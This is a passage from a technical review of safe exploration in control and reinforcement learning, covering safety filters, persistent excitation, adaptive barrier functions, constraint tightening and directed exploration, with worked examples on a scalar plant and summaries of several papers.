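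The algorithms that became stuck because of action aliasing are therefore not counterexamples. They failed to find the best policy in the filtered environment, so they did not meet the condition for convergence. But many neural actor-critics are not guaranteed to meet it, and aliasing can make this harder. The theorem establishes that a good policy exists for the learner to find, but not how many steps it takes to find it. Oh and colleagues leave the rate of convergence to future work.

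### Training a simulated car with a filter

Oh and colleagues tested two filters on a simulated two-wheeled car from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark. In the Goal task, the car drives to a fixed target among four pillars inside a square wall. In the Circle task, it gets more reward for driving quickly along a circle inside the wall. Touching a pillar or crossing the wall counts as a violation.

Both filters use a fallback policy trained beforehand. The value-based filter relies on a neural network's estimate of whether the car can remain safe. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and accepts the action if the car reaches a state known to be safe, such as standing still.

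They trained soft actor-critic with each filter and, as a baseline, without one, ending the episode at each violation in the baseline runs. The second baseline was constrained policy optimization (CPO), which limits the expected number or cost of violations but does not rule them out. They trained each method five times and compared violations after 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

The rollout-based filter allowed no violations on either task. The value-based filter allowed some because of errors in its neural network, but fewer than either baseline. On Goal, both filtered learners reached about the same return as the unfiltered one. On Circle, the learner with the rollout-based filter improved much faster than the others and reached a higher final return. CPO had a lower return on both tasks within the allotted steps.

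Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter helped on Circle because a car that drives faster for more reward is more likely to hit the wall. The filter replaces the dangerous actions, so more of the data comes from safe, productive driving. On Goal, the car can often reach the target without coming near an obstacle, so the filter has fewer dangerous actions to replace.

That explanation is plausible, but the unfiltered learner's episode also ended at every violation, while the filtered learner could keep driving and collect data from later in the episode. This could speed up learning even if the filter made the actions less varied. Returning the unfiltered car to a safe position after each violation and letting it continue would help separate the two effects. The filter also contains knowledge that the unfiltered learner lacked. A full count of the data would include the simulator steps used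 to train the fallback policy and run the rollouts.

### Penalties and safe resets on a quadrotor

*Safety Filtering While Training* tested three changes to training, separately and in combination, on a simulated quadrotor and a real Crazyflie 2.0. The first ran a predictive filter during training, the second penalised the filter's corrections in the reward, and the third redrew each episode's starting state until the filter could find a safe plan from it.

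Together, the changes eliminated violations during training, made learning more sample-efficient, reduced chattering and improved the final performance with the filter. A controller trained with PPO but without the filter tracked its path poorly when it later flew with the filter, because the two interacted in ways that training had not covered. Training with the filter and a penalty weight of one produced smoother, more accurate flight.

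A correction penalty moves the policy's mean away from the cap, so more of the exploration noise reaches the plant. The penalty could therefore help the learner even if the only goal were a high return with the filter in place.

Safe resets provide data from a wider range of states. Under a fixed gain without exploration noise, a new starting state adds nothing, but with a filter it can help. With a policy gain of 0.10, the barrier filter with η = 0.5 intervenes when x is beyond ±0.83. If starting states are spread evenly from −1 to 1, about one in six episodes begins with the filter active, which sets the input by a different rule.

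The chattering measure sums the squared changes in the input from one step to the next. Independent exploration noise with variance σ² adds 2σ² per step on average, so the measure counts probing as chattering. A controller can improve its score by removing useless switching at the limit, or by removing variation that would have helped a learner.

### Policies that must work without the filter

Oh and colleagues keep the filter after training, and the quadrotor experiments also use one then. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) wanted a policy that could run without a filter. Limited computing power and noisy state estimates made a filter difficult to run on their humanoid robot.

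They argue that filtering alone is not enough for this purpose because the policy may never learn the constraint. On the scalar plant at x = 1, for example, action aliasing keeps training from favoring a proposal of −0.1 over one of +1. Without the filter, the first would take the state to 1.1 and the second to 2.2.

CBF-RL adds a reward term based on the barrier function. The filter still corrects dangerous actions during training, but the policy receives less reward when it proposes them, so it learns to avoid them. The learner can't get this information from the filtered plant, because it never experiences what happens beyond the limit. The method works only as well as the designer's barrier function describes the danger.

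Yang and colleagues trained the policies with PPO in simulation, on a two-dimensional navigation task with randomly varied dynamics and on a Unitree G1 humanoid. The real G1 then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a runtime filter, under commands that would make policies trained without CBF-RL fail. Those policies were trained with neither the filter nor the barrier reward, so the humanoid comparison doesn't separate their effects.

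Yang and colleagues also claim that filtering can restrict exploration so much that a complex robot fails to discover new or efficient behaviour. This is compatible with Oh and colleagues' theorem, because a perfect filter keeps the best safe behaviour available to the learner but can still make it harder to find. A strict filter can remove that behaviour from the learner's options. If the policy has to run without the filter, the return it earned with the filter doesn't measure how well it will perform.

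### What return curves cannot show

These training experiments mainly compare returns, violations and smoothness, none of which measures how much the learner could infer about the plant. A filtered learner's return can rise faster because it crashes less, has longer episodes or starts in better states, even while the smallest eigenvalue of its information matrix falls.

Equal returns also don't show that the data were equally informative. Suppose two learners control the scalar plant with a gain of 0.79 and unit process noise, and no safety limit binds. One adds exploration noise with a variance of 0.003, and the other adds none. Over 10,000 steps, the first could estimate b with a standard error of about 0.18, while the second could not separate a from b at all. The exploration noise raises the first learner's average cost by only 0.009, from 1.95 to 1.96. The process noise gives the average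 cost over that many steps a standard error of about 0.03, so the two return curves would look the same.

The difference would appear only when the plant or the task changed, as in the earlier example where b doubled. To detect it earlier, an experimenter would have to compute the information matrix from the executed actions, with and without the filter. Schiffer and Janson's algorithm already computes a close equivalent to set its safety margin, so this adds almost no work for a small linear plant.

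## What happens when the filter must learn the plant too?

Most of the filters in the scalar examples used the exact values of a and b. A filter that has to learn them relies on the same data as the controller. While the model is uncertain, the filter needs a wide safety margin, which leaves little room for exploration noise. Weak noise provides little information, so the model stays uncertain and the margin stays wide.

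### When the loop stalls

Let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of the information matrix of all the data so far. The error in the estimates of a and b is then at most about β/√λ, where β depends on the disturbances and on how certain the designer wants to be. This error shifts the predicted next state by at most β/√λ times the size of the regressor (x, u). If the regressor is never larger than d, the filter can use the margin

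m = c/√λ, with c = βd

Suppose the scalar plant's state must stay between −1 and 1, and the controller cancels the current state and adds noise, u = −1.2x + e, so the next state is e. Ignoring the room needed for the next disturbance, the filter can allow noise of up to 1 − m in either direction. If the designer always applies noise of that size with a random sign, each step adds about 0.32(1 − m)² to λ on average. The table shows the results for c = 1.

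| λ at the start | Margin | Largest noise allowed | Steps until the margin is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 1 or more | 0 | Never |
| 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.01 | About 730 |
| 1.21 | 0.91 | 0.09 | About 120 |
| 2.25 | 0.67 | 0.33 | About 30 |

If λ is below 1, the filter allows no exploration noise, so λ never grows. Just above 1, the filter loosens very slowly, because the information grows with the square of the room it leaves for noise. A little more data at the start therefore saves a lot of time later.

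The loop can also close again if the plant changes and the learner has to forget old data. With a forgetting factor of 0.98 and c = 0.5, the margin settles at about 0.15 if it starts below 0.85. Otherwise it widens until the filter allows no noise. If the designer switches off the noise after the margin has settled, the margin passes 0.85 after about 175 steps, and switching the noise back on after that doesn't stop it from widening. If c is much above 1, the loop closes wherever the margin starts.

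### A learned filter for unknown linear plants

Farokhi, Leong and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Safety Filters for Unknown Discrete-Time Linear Systems*, developed a filter with this kind of margin. It estimates the plant by least squares while the plant runs, and executes the action closest to the proposed one that keeps the predicted next state inside the tightened limits. For a plant with one state, the margin is

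dβ/√λ + √(2r/δ)

where r is an upper bound on the variance of the process noise and δ is the acceptable probability of a violation at the next step. Here λ includes a small constant that makes the estimates well defined before there are enough data.

The first term covers the model error. Farokhi and colleagues prove that it goes to zero if the data are persistently exciting. The second term covers the next disturbance and doesn't shrink as the model improves. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and δ = 5%, it is 0.63, more than six standard deviations, because it comes from a bound that doesn't use the noise's Gaussian shape. They reduce this term by also estimating the noise covariance.

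The proof assumes that the executed actions and the states are persistently exciting, but the filter restricts both. Whether the assumption holds depends on where the policy's noise-free action starts. If it starts well inside the tightened limit, enough noise gets through to shrink the margin, which lets more noise through. If it starts beyond the limit, the filter may block too much noise for the margin to shrink.

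The assumption is also stronger than necessary for a plant that never changes. When the signals are bounded, β² grows only like log t, so the margin for model error shrinks to zero whenever λ grows faster than log t. Exploration noise with a variance of 1/√t would be enough if it reached the plant unfiltered, even though it isn't persistently exciting.

The safety theorem also requires that at least one action satisfy the tightened limits, which can fail before any data arrive. At that point, the first term of the margin is at least d times the designer's upper bound on the size of (a, b). On the scalar plant, with states up to 1, inputs up to 2.2 and a bound of 1.6, that is at least 5.1, far more than the limit of 1. Farokhi and colleagues suggest keeping the states and inputs in small sets at first, which shrinks the margin. But if the filter has to enforce the smaller state limit, the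 room inside that limit shrinks too, so this doesn't by itself make an action admissible.

Starting the scalar plant at zero helps more. If disturbances are negligible and inputs stay within ±0.1, the state of any plant that satisfies the bound of 1.6 stays within the real limit of 1 for four steps. Without noise, two steps with different ratios of input to state are enough to identify a and b. With larger disturbances, four steps may not provide enough information to identify them well enough for the filter to use.

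### Adaptive barrier functions

An adaptive barrier function gets its safety guarantee from the rule that updates the estimates, instead of from a statistical error bound. The update and the filter together keep a combination of the safety margin h and the parameter error from crossing zero. In the robust adaptive version for one unknown parameter, the filter keeps

h ≥ (largest possible parameter error)² / (2 × adaptation gain)

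A higher gain reduces this buffer but makes the estimates change more abruptly. Data can also reduce the buffer by ruling out some parameter values. According to *An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control (Extended Version)* (Fisher, Autenrieb and Annaswamy, 2025), only persistent excitation can remove the conservatism that remains in these methods.

They avoid this requirement by basing the buffer on the tracking error. The controller makes the plant follow a reference model whose equations are known exactly, and the filter changes the signal sent to that model. As in ordinary adaptive control, the tracking error can go to zero while the parameter estimates are still wrong.

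For example, suppose a plant with one state has an unknown constant force acting on it, and the estimate of that force could be off by 0.4. The reference model returns to zero at a rate of 1 and is currently 0.2 from the limit. If the barrier condition also uses a rate of 1, the reference may approach the limit at a speed of up to

0.2 − 0.4 × |tracking error| / 0.2

apart from a small constant margin that the designer chooses. With a tracking error of 0.1, the reference can't move any closer. With an error of 0.01, it can approach at 0.18, even if the estimated force is no more accurate than before.

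Fisher and colleagues prove that the plant stays safe throughout and that the buffer goes to zero without any excitation condition. The theorem requires the unknown terms to act through the same channels as the input. It also requires known bounds on the parameters, a bounded safe set and a reference model that starts far enough inside the limits. The plant equation includes no disturbances or actuator limits. A second design covers plants where the strength of each input is also unknown.

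### Safety with and without convergence

Kamaldar (2026), in *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty*, goes further and uses no margin for parameter error at all. The filter treats the current estimate as true, and the update rule has to prevent violations. Kamaldar derives that rule from the sum of

- −ln(h/(1+h)), which becomes infinite at the safety limit
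- a measure of the distance from the controller's target
- the squared parameter error.

If this sum stays finite, the state can't reach the limit. One part of the update reduces the prediction error. Another part makes the plant look more dangerous to the filter, and its strength is proportional to 1/(h(1+h)). That factor grows from 0.5 at h = 1 to about 9 at h = 0.1 and about 99 at h = 0.01, so the estimate can become cautious instead of accurate near the limit.

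Kamaldar proves safety for every constant parameter within the known bounds, without requiring persistent excitation. With persistent excitation, the parameter estimates also converge exponentially. Three simulations compare the method with a robust filter that always allows for the worst-case parameters.

In the first, a car follows another whose speed changes every 25 seconds. The three unknowns are the coefficients of a constant resistance force, one proportional to speed and one proportional to speed squared. The estimates didn't converge, because at a steady speed the car's motion reveals only the total resistance. Combining data from four different speeds could in principle identify all three coefficients, but this update rule stores no past data. The car still stayed safe and came within 0.17 m of the required following distance, compared with 2.81 m for the robust filter.

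In the second example, a robot drives around a circular obstacle while an unknown drift is added to its velocity. Here the estimates converged, and the robot reached its target in 7.42 seconds instead of 8.40. Kamaldar says they converged because the curved path excites both components of the drift. But the drift affects the velocity equally in every state, so the paper's own excitation condition would hold even if the robot stood still. The estimates converged because the drift was easy to observe, so the example doesn't show that useful exploration remained after filtering.

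In the third simulation, a drone has to fly through a 0.4 m gap in an unknown crosswind. The robust filter's margins around the two obstacles overlap, so the drone stops in front of the gap. The adaptive filter learns the wind and lets the drone through. The robust filter never updates its bounds, so this isn't a stalled loop either. The drone could have measured the wind from its acceleration while hovering, and a robust filter that used those data might have let it through.

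All three examples assume that the effect of the input is known, so they avoid the scalar learner's difficulty in separating a from b. The proof that an admissible action always exists also assumes that the input has no limit. In the car simulation, both controllers reached the limit on wheel force, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover that run. The theorem allows bounded errors in the measured acceleration but no unmodelled force on the plant. Such a force could use up a margin of 0.17 m.

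### When no action is admissible

A filter with a margin can run out of admissible actions while the plant is still inside its limits. Suppose the scalar plant's estimates are correct, but the filter has to allow for an error of up to ε in (a, b). The best action at state x is −1.2x, for which the predicted next state is zero, and its margin is

ε × √(x² + (1.2x)²) ≈ 1.56ε|x|

With ε = 0.8, this exceeds 1 when |x| is above 0.8, so no action is admissible there. A filter that checks only the next step can still let the plant move to x = 0.9. If ε is 1 or more, b could be zero, and the designer has no basis for a backup controller.

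*Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2025) proposes exploration in this situation. The method uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both a prediction and its uncertainty. While some action satisfies the robust barrier condition, the filter works as usual. When none does, a bandit-type algorithm, which learns by trying uncertain options, uses the barrier function to help choose actions and adds the results to the model. It therefore collects data about the actions that could restore safety.

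This reverses the stalled loop, because high uncertainty now triggers exploration instead of preventing it. Capone and colleagues prove the method is safe even if the designer starts with no model and no backup controller. The proof assumes the plant's dynamics belong to a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, which roughly means they are smooth in a way the Gaussian process can represent.

Exploration of this kind also needs fast feedback. Suppose the scalar plant is at x = 0.9 and b is −1 instead of 1. A first attempt with u = −1 takes the state to 2.08, and the learner detects the error too late. If it could measure the state and correct the input 100 times within that step, one wrong attempt would move the state by only about 0.01.

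### How far a safe region can grow

For a linear plant, data from anywhere in the safe set apply everywhere, so the loop depends only on the amount and variety of the data. For a nonlinear plant, the learner must also predict what happens in states where it has no data. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) studies how far such a learner can get.

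Their feasible zone is a set of state-action pairs from which the plant can stay safe forever, even under the worst predictions of an uncertain model. The model gives a set of possible next states for each pair. The method alternates between two steps:

1. Find the largest feasible zone under the current model.
2. Explore that whole zone, and use the results to rule out possible next states both inside and outside it.

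Yang and colleagues prove that the zone never shrinks and the model's uncertainty never grows. The process stops at an equilibrium where neither can improve. They also prove that the zone can grow only if data from inside it reduce the uncertainty about some pair outside it. This requires assuming continuity, so they use a Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how fast the next state can change as the state and action change. If L = 2, a pair 0.1 away from a known pair has a next state within 0.2 of the known pair's next state.

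They tested the method on a double integrator with integer states and actions and a true Lipschitz constant of 1.73. In the default setting, the initial model is exact for states within 2 units of the origin and actions within 1, and uncertain everywhere else. The last column compares the final zone with the largest one possible if the plant were fully known.

| Change from the default | Rounds | Share of the largest possible zone |
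|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 100% |
| Exact only for states within 1 unit | 2 | 0.44% |
| Exact only at the origin | 1 | 0.04% |
| L overestimated as 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| L overestimated as 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |
| L overestimated as 2.50 | 1 | 0.84% |

A small change in prior knowledge makes the difference between complete success and almost none, much as in the scalar loop. The initial uncertainty outside the exact region mattered less in this task. Increasing the radius of that uncertainty from 1 to 10 raised the number of rounds from 3 to 11, but the method still found the whole zone.

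A pendulum reached only 52% of its largest possible zone in the default setting. Part of that gap may come from the algorithm, which uses an approximation because ruling out every impossible next state would take too much computation. A unicycle avoiding an obstacle reached 95.78% of its largest possible zone without any exactly known region, because some states were far enough from the obstacle to be safe even under a poor model.

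The method had no violations in these tests, but the setting is favourable. The plants are deterministic, so one visit to a state-action pair reveals its next state exactly, and the method can start an episode in any state. A learner with noisy measurements would have to visit the same pairs repeatedly, and weak excitation could stall it even where continuity would let the zone grow.

### A filter that avoids uncertain regions

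Listing every state and action is impractical for larger robots. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) replaces the exact sets with neural networks. Its method, Dyna-SAuR, trains an ensemble of dynamics models and treats a prediction as certain if the models agree closely enough. It then trains a filter inside the learned model to avoid failures and uncertain regions.

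The filter divides the possible actions with a flat boundary and executes the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposes. A penalty on restrictiveness discourages unnecessary blocking. Once the filter passes an evaluation, the policy trains with it and collects data from the real environment. The next round retrains the models with this data, so the region where they are certain can grow and the filter can become less strict.

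The filter must allow some uncertainty, or the learner would never see anything new. The region grows because the filter accepts predictions up to a level of disagreement that the designer chooses, and because the networks generalise to nearby states. Setting that level too low can stall the loop, while setting it too high makes the filter rely on predictions that may be wrong.

Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR in simulation on two tasks, with ten random seeds each. In one, a cart balancing a pole had to reach a goal near its physical limits. In the other, a two-legged walker with 17 state variables and six inputs had to move without falling. Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than every baseline. On the cart task, it failed at most once per seed and earned a higher return than the other safe methods. On the walker, it earned a similar return to PPO-Lagrangian,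 which penalises failures but doesn't filter actions. An unfiltered model-based learner earned higher returns on both tasks but failed far more often.

The cart started with data far from the goal, and the region where its model was certain grew until the policy could reach the goal. This is good evidence that the loop can be broken with a learned filter. The walker's region grew less, and its return stopped improving. Eisele and colleagues name slow expansion in high-dimensional spaces as a limitation and suggest actively exploring the dynamics model.

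Dyna-SAuR also needs initial data from the environment. In the comparison, baselines without offline data had an equal number of interactions before failures were counted, so the totals exclude any failures during the collection of the initial dataset. On a physical robot, someone would have to collect that data safely before the learned filter exists.

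## How can a plant be excited without breaking its safety limits?

A designer can keep a filter from removing exploration noise by reserving a margin for the noise in advance, as the robust predictive controller described earlier does. In this method, called constraint tightening, the controller computes a noise-free action that stays inside the limits by that margin, then adds noise too small to use it up.

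### Reserving room for the noise

Suppose the scalar plant must keep x between −1 and 1, the exploration noise e is never larger than η, and the process noise w is never larger than 0.05. The controller plans a nominal path z(t+1) = 1.2z(t) + v(t), as if there were no noise, and applies

u(t) = v(t) − 0.7(x(t) − z(t)) + e(t)

The middle term pulls the plant back towards the path. The deviation from the path halves at each step before new noise arrives, so if it starts at zero it can't exceed

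(η + 0.05)(1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 2(η + 0.05)

If z stays at least this far inside the limits, x is safe for any noise within the assumed bound. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so the guarantee covers it only if the designer truncates it.

To see how much reward is lost, suppose the reward at each step equals the state, as for a machine that earns more when it runs faster. The best nominal path then lies at the edge of the tightened range. The table gives the number of steps needed to estimate b with a standard error of 0.01 when the exploration noise is either +η or −η, the process noise is uniform, and the learner also has to estimate a constant disturbance.

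| Noise limit η | Nominal safe range | Reward lost per step | Steps needed | Total reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.9 | 0 | Never enough | – |
| 0.05 | ±0.8 | 0.1 | 3,300 | 330 |
| 0.1 | ±0.7 | 0.2 | 830 | 170 |
| 0.2 | ±0.5 | 0.4 | 210 | 80 |

Doubling the noise doubles the loss per step but cuts the number of steps to a quarter, so the total loss halves. Exploring strongly for a short time and then stopping therefore reduces the total loss here. In LQR without limits, the loss per step grows with the square of the noise, so the total would be the same at every noise level. The limits also cap the noise, because at η = 0.45 the nominal range shrinks to a single point.

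The safety margin also depends on the feedback gain. With the deadbeat gain of 1.2, deviations last only one step and the margin is half as wide as with a gain of 0.7, so noise of 0.1 leaves a nominal range of ±0.85 instead of ±0.7. But with unit cost weights, the higher gain increases the cost due to process noise by 23%. The best gain therefore depends on the noise, the limits and the cost.

### One controller that excites and regulates

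In *Safely Learning to Control the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator*, Dean, Tu and colleagues (2019) choose the feedback and the safety margins by solving one optimisation problem. The designer starts with rough estimates of the plant's matrices and a known limit on their errors.

Optimising the gain directly is difficult because the state depends on powers of the closed-loop matrix, which makes the limits non-convex in the gain. Dean and colleagues instead use system level synthesis, which optimises how the state and input respond over time to a single disturbance. On the scalar plant, let p(j) and q(j) be the state and input responses at the j-th step, for a disturbance of size one. They must satisfy

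p(1) = 1 and p(j+1) = 1.2p(j) + q(j)

The largest possible deviation is the disturbance limit times |p(1)| + |p(2)| + …, which is a convex function of the responses. A gain of 0.7 gives the responses 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, which add up to 2. The deadbeat gain gives 1, 0, 0. The optimisation can also produce responses that no fixed gain would give, such as 1, 0.3, 0.

This calculation treats exploration noise as an additional disturbance, and model error as a disturbance that depends on the plant's state and input. Suppose the estimates of a and b are each off by up to 0.05, and the estimated closed loop halves the state at each step under a gain of 0.7. A disturbance of size one produces states whose sizes add up to 2 and inputs whose sizes add up to 1.4, so the model error can create new disturbances totaling up to 0.05 × 3.4 = 0.17. Those disturbances create more in turn, so the total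 margin grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.17) ≈ 1.2. With errors of 0.3, each disturbance could create new ones totaling more than its own size, and this calculation would no longer guarantee safety.

If the optimiser finds a solution, that solution certifies that the controller is safe with the chosen noise. Otherwise the designer has to reduce the noise, loosen the limits or find better initial estimates.

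While this controller runs, least squares estimates the plant. Dean and colleagues prove that after enough steps T the error is at most of order

(σ_w C / σ_η) √((n + m)/T)

apart from a logarithmic factor. The exploration noise σ_η, the n states and the m inputs affect this bound as they do in the earlier theorem on noise added after a safe policy. The bound also grows with the process noise σ_w and with C, a limit on how strongly the controller's inputs react to disturbances.

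The designer then computes a final controller from the new estimates. Its performance loss relative to the best controller has one part proportional to the estimation error and another caused by the remaining safety margins. The second part disappears once the error is small enough, unless the best controller operates at a limit. In that case, any estimation error forces the final controller to keep some distance from that limit.

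The simulation used a double integrator with states limited to ±8, inputs to ±4 and process noise to 0.1. The initial model errors were 0.1. The controller added exploration noise of up to 0.5, and the model estimates improved over 400 trials. The largest exploration noise for which a safe controller existed fell with tighter state limits and rose with better initial estimates. For the final controller, the conditions behind the cost guarantee failed at model errors of 0.05 or more, but at 0.03 or less the margins added almost nothing to the control cost. The exploration noise was stronger than the process noise, a case the estimation theorem leaves out for simplicity.

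### Learning and improving in one run

Dean and colleagues' controller doesn't improve until the learning phase is over. *Safe Adaptive Learning-based Control for Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulators with Regret Guarantees* (Li, Das and colleagues, 2021) updates its controller repeatedly in a single run without resetting the plant. The controller uses its current model to reconstruct the last H disturbances, and the plant's input is a weighted sum of them plus bounded noise. The excitation level is the bound on that noise.

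The algorithm tightens the state limit for four reasons. The table applies the corresponding formulas to the scalar plant, with a feedback gain of 0.7 already in place. It assumes that the process noise is at most 0.05, the additional input is at most 1, and every candidate model has b no larger than 1 and at least halves the state at each step.

| Reason for the margin | Formula | Example | Margin |
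|---|---|---|---|
| Model error up to r | 4.8r | r = 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Exploration noise up to η | 2η | η = 0.1 | 0.20 |
| Disturbances older than H steps | 0.5^H | H = 10 | 0.001 |
| Policy changes of up to Δ per step | 0.2√H Δ | H = 10, Δ = 0.01 | 0.006 |

The process noise takes up another 0.1, which leaves about 0.45 of the original range. Model error takes up the most, so the initial estimates need to be accurate. Without exploration noise, the initial error would have to be below about 0.19 for a safe policy to exist under these formulas, and the regret theorem requires it to be below about 0.05. Li and colleagues suggest exploring first with a known safe policy if the initial model is worse.

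The margin for policy changes is small but necessary, because switching between two safe policies can itself be unsafe. Suppose disturbances can reach 0.6 on the scalar plant with its gain of 0.7. One policy cancels what remains of each disturbance after one step, so the state never exceeds 0.6. Another waits one step longer, and the state never exceeds 0.9. If the controller switches abruptly from the first to the second, the second policy cancels a disturbance that the first has already removed. The state can then reach

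0.6 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) = 1.05

which breaks the limit of 1. Li and colleagues' SafeTransit procedure avoids this by changing the policy in small steps. It goes through an intermediate policy that is safe under both the old and the new margins, because a straight path between the two policies could leave both safe sets.

Learning proceeds in episodes, each twice as long as the last. An episode begins with an exploration phase in which the noise has a constant bound. The model is then updated, and the rest of the episode runs without exploration noise. In an episode of length T, exploration lasts about T^(2/3) steps. The regret against the best safe linear controller is then of order T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors, and the safety limits hold throughout with high probability.

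The noise-free phase improves this rate. In their analysis, the extra cost per step is proportional to η + r, because the controller must stay further from its limits to allow for both the noise and the model error. If the noise never stops, the error r is about 1/(η√T), and the best constant noise level is T^(−1/4). With unit constants and T = 10,000, the total extra cost is then about 2,000, compared with about 930 in the earlier calculation, where exploration stopped after T^(2/3) steps. In the table of noise limits, too, strong noise for a short time added less cost than weak noise for a long time.

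They left open whether T^(2/3) is the best possible rate in this setting. Schiffer and Janson later achieved a √T rate for plants with one state and one input, partly because the safety limits can provide variation. Li and colleagues' algorithm covers larger plants, but it must start near the target state, and its bound grows quickly with the number of states and inputs.

### Making excitation a constraint in the plan

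Random noise is wasteful when the planned action already provides new information. A predictive controller can instead constrain its plan to be informative, for example by keeping the smallest eigenvalue of the information matrix above a chosen level.

This requirement is non-convex. Suppose the scalar plant has run only under u = −0.7x and is now at x = 0.5. The input −0.35 would not help the learner separate a from b. If the designer requires the input to differ from −0.35 by at least 0.1, the controller may choose any input at or below −0.45, or at or above −0.25. The average of two acceptable inputs can therefore be unacceptable, which can't happen in a convex problem. The controller has to solve for each side separately and compare the results. If it made such a choice at each of 10 steps, there could be 1,024 combinations.

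The controller must also remain able to satisfy the requirement later, which it can do by reserving room for a deviation of 0.1 in both directions. For any input it would otherwise choose, at least one of the two deviations, +0.1 or −0.1, gives an input at least 0.1 away from −0.35, and the reserved room makes both safe.

*Data-Enabled Predictive Iterative Control* (Zhang, Zuliani and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea in a controller that plans directly from recorded data. The controller repeats the same task from the same starting point and keeps the data from every attempt. As in Willems' fundamental lemma, combinations of recorded stretches of length L can represent every possible trajectory of that length only if the data matrix has rank mL + n, so richer data let the controller plan further ahead.

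Before each step, the algorithm checks whether the planned input would add a linearly independent column to the matrix. If so, it adds no disturbance. Otherwise, it finds a vector perpendicular to all the recorded columns and chooses a disturbance that gives the new column a nonzero inner product with that vector. Once this procedure starts, the rank rises by exactly one at every step, so the designer knows in advance how many steps are needed. A robust plan with tightened limits keeps the plant within its safety limits despite the disturbance.

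A second version puts the excitation requirement inside the planning problem and penalises the size of the disturbance. The problem then becomes a mixed-integer quadratic programme, in which the solver chooses among discrete options as well as continuous values. Zhang and colleagues use the same argument about the two directions to prove that a solution always exists at the next step if the reserved disturbance is at least as large as the required excitation.

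They tested both versions on a simulated plant with four states and two inputs. The first safe trajectory, which included small random disturbances, allowed a planning horizon of 8 steps. The target horizon of 50 steps required the matrix to reach rank 112.

| Attempt | Cost with a fixed horizon of 8 | Horizon and cost with no added disturbance | Horizon and cost with two-stage exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
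| 1 | 7.784 | 8, 7.819 | 8, 7.827 |
| 2 | 7.766 | 17, 7.756 | 50, 7.748 |
| 3 | 7.762 | 19, 7.750 | 50, 7.748 |
| 4 | 7.761 | 20, 7.749 | 50, 7.748 |

Active exploration reached the target horizon after one attempt but barely improved control. It took four attempts to recover the first attempt's extra cost relative to the fixed horizon. Including the excitation constraint in the plan lowered the first attempt's cost by only 0.0004 and raised the average computing time from 0.058 to 0.757 seconds.

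Their guarantees also assume that the plant has no process or measurement noise. Without noise, even a tiny disturbance can raise the rank of the data matrix, but with noisy sensors it would provide almost no useful information. A practical version would need to keep the matrix's smallest singular value large enough, instead of checking its rank.

Robust adaptive predictive control learns a model of the plant while keeping the plant within its limits under every remaining candidate model. According to Li and colleagues, most such methods guarantee that the limits hold and that a feasible plan continues to exist, but do not bound how much performance the learner loses over a finite time compared with a controller that knows the plant.

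### Seeking what the model doesn't know

Directed exploration chooses whole trajectories for the information they are likely to provide. On a linear plant with one input, it can have little advantage over random noise. If the safe range for the noise is ±η, uniform noise has a variance of η²/3, while always choosing −η or η gives η². The directed learner therefore needs about a third as much data as one using uniform noise, but random noise that takes only the values ±η does equally well.

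The difference is much larger when useful data are far away. Suppose an input moves a cart by up to 0.1 per step, and the learner needs data from a place 10 units away. A directed plan can get there in 100 steps. Random steps of ±0.1 would typically move the cart only 1 unit in 100 steps, and would take on the order of 10,000 steps to move it 10 units. On a nonlinear plant, data collected near the start may not reveal how the plant behaves at the distant point.

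*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) presents a reinforcement learning method that explores within safety limits. A probabilistic model gives a range of plausible dynamics. In each episode, the algorithm considers only policies that are safe under the worst plausible model, and chooses the one whose trajectory has the greatest total uncertainty about the dynamics. The new data shrink the range of plausible models, so more policies qualify as safe. After a fixed number of episodes, the algorithm switches to maximising the reward under the same safety rule.

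The algorithm selects a safe policy before the episode starts, whereas a filter corrects a policy's actions one by one. Safety filters can lead to "arbitrarily bad exploration", according to As and colleagues. This can happen when a filter executes the same action for every proposal, but the theorem for perfect filters shows that such filters don't have to exclude the best safe policy.

As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode is safe and the final policy is close to the best one the algorithm can reach by expanding its initial safe set. "Safe" here means that the expected total cost of an episode stays below a limit, so a single run can still exceed it. Apart from terms that depend on the model and the amount of data, the bound on the number of episodes needed grows with the inverse square of the allowed error and the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling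 the length multiplies that part of the bound by 64.

With Gaussian process models, the method stayed within the safety limits on simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks over ten episodes of exploration. An unsafe exploration method and a version that ignored model uncertainty both broke the limits, though they reached higher final rewards. On a harder cart-pole task with sparse rewards, uniformly random exploration did not produce a useful policy, even though it was allowed to break the limits. This random baseline drew each action independently, so the test doesn't show how directed exploration compares with correlated noise added to a competent policy.

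For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks. This version violated the safety limits much less than the baselines did. But every method first collected data for 200,000 steps without having to be safe, and doing that on a physical robot would require supervision or a safe initial controller.

### Exploring without resets

ActSafe starts a new episode after each policy, but many physical plants can't simply return to their starting state. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for resets. Its planner searches for a policy that satisfies the limits and returns to a known safe set under every plausible model. Under at least one of those models, the policy must also visit a state and action where the uncertainty exceeds a threshold.

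The attempt is informative whether or not the plant follows the predicted trajectory. If the plant stays close to the prediction, it passes near the uncertain point. If it departs by more than noise and small model errors can explain, it must have passed through some other point where the model was inaccurate.

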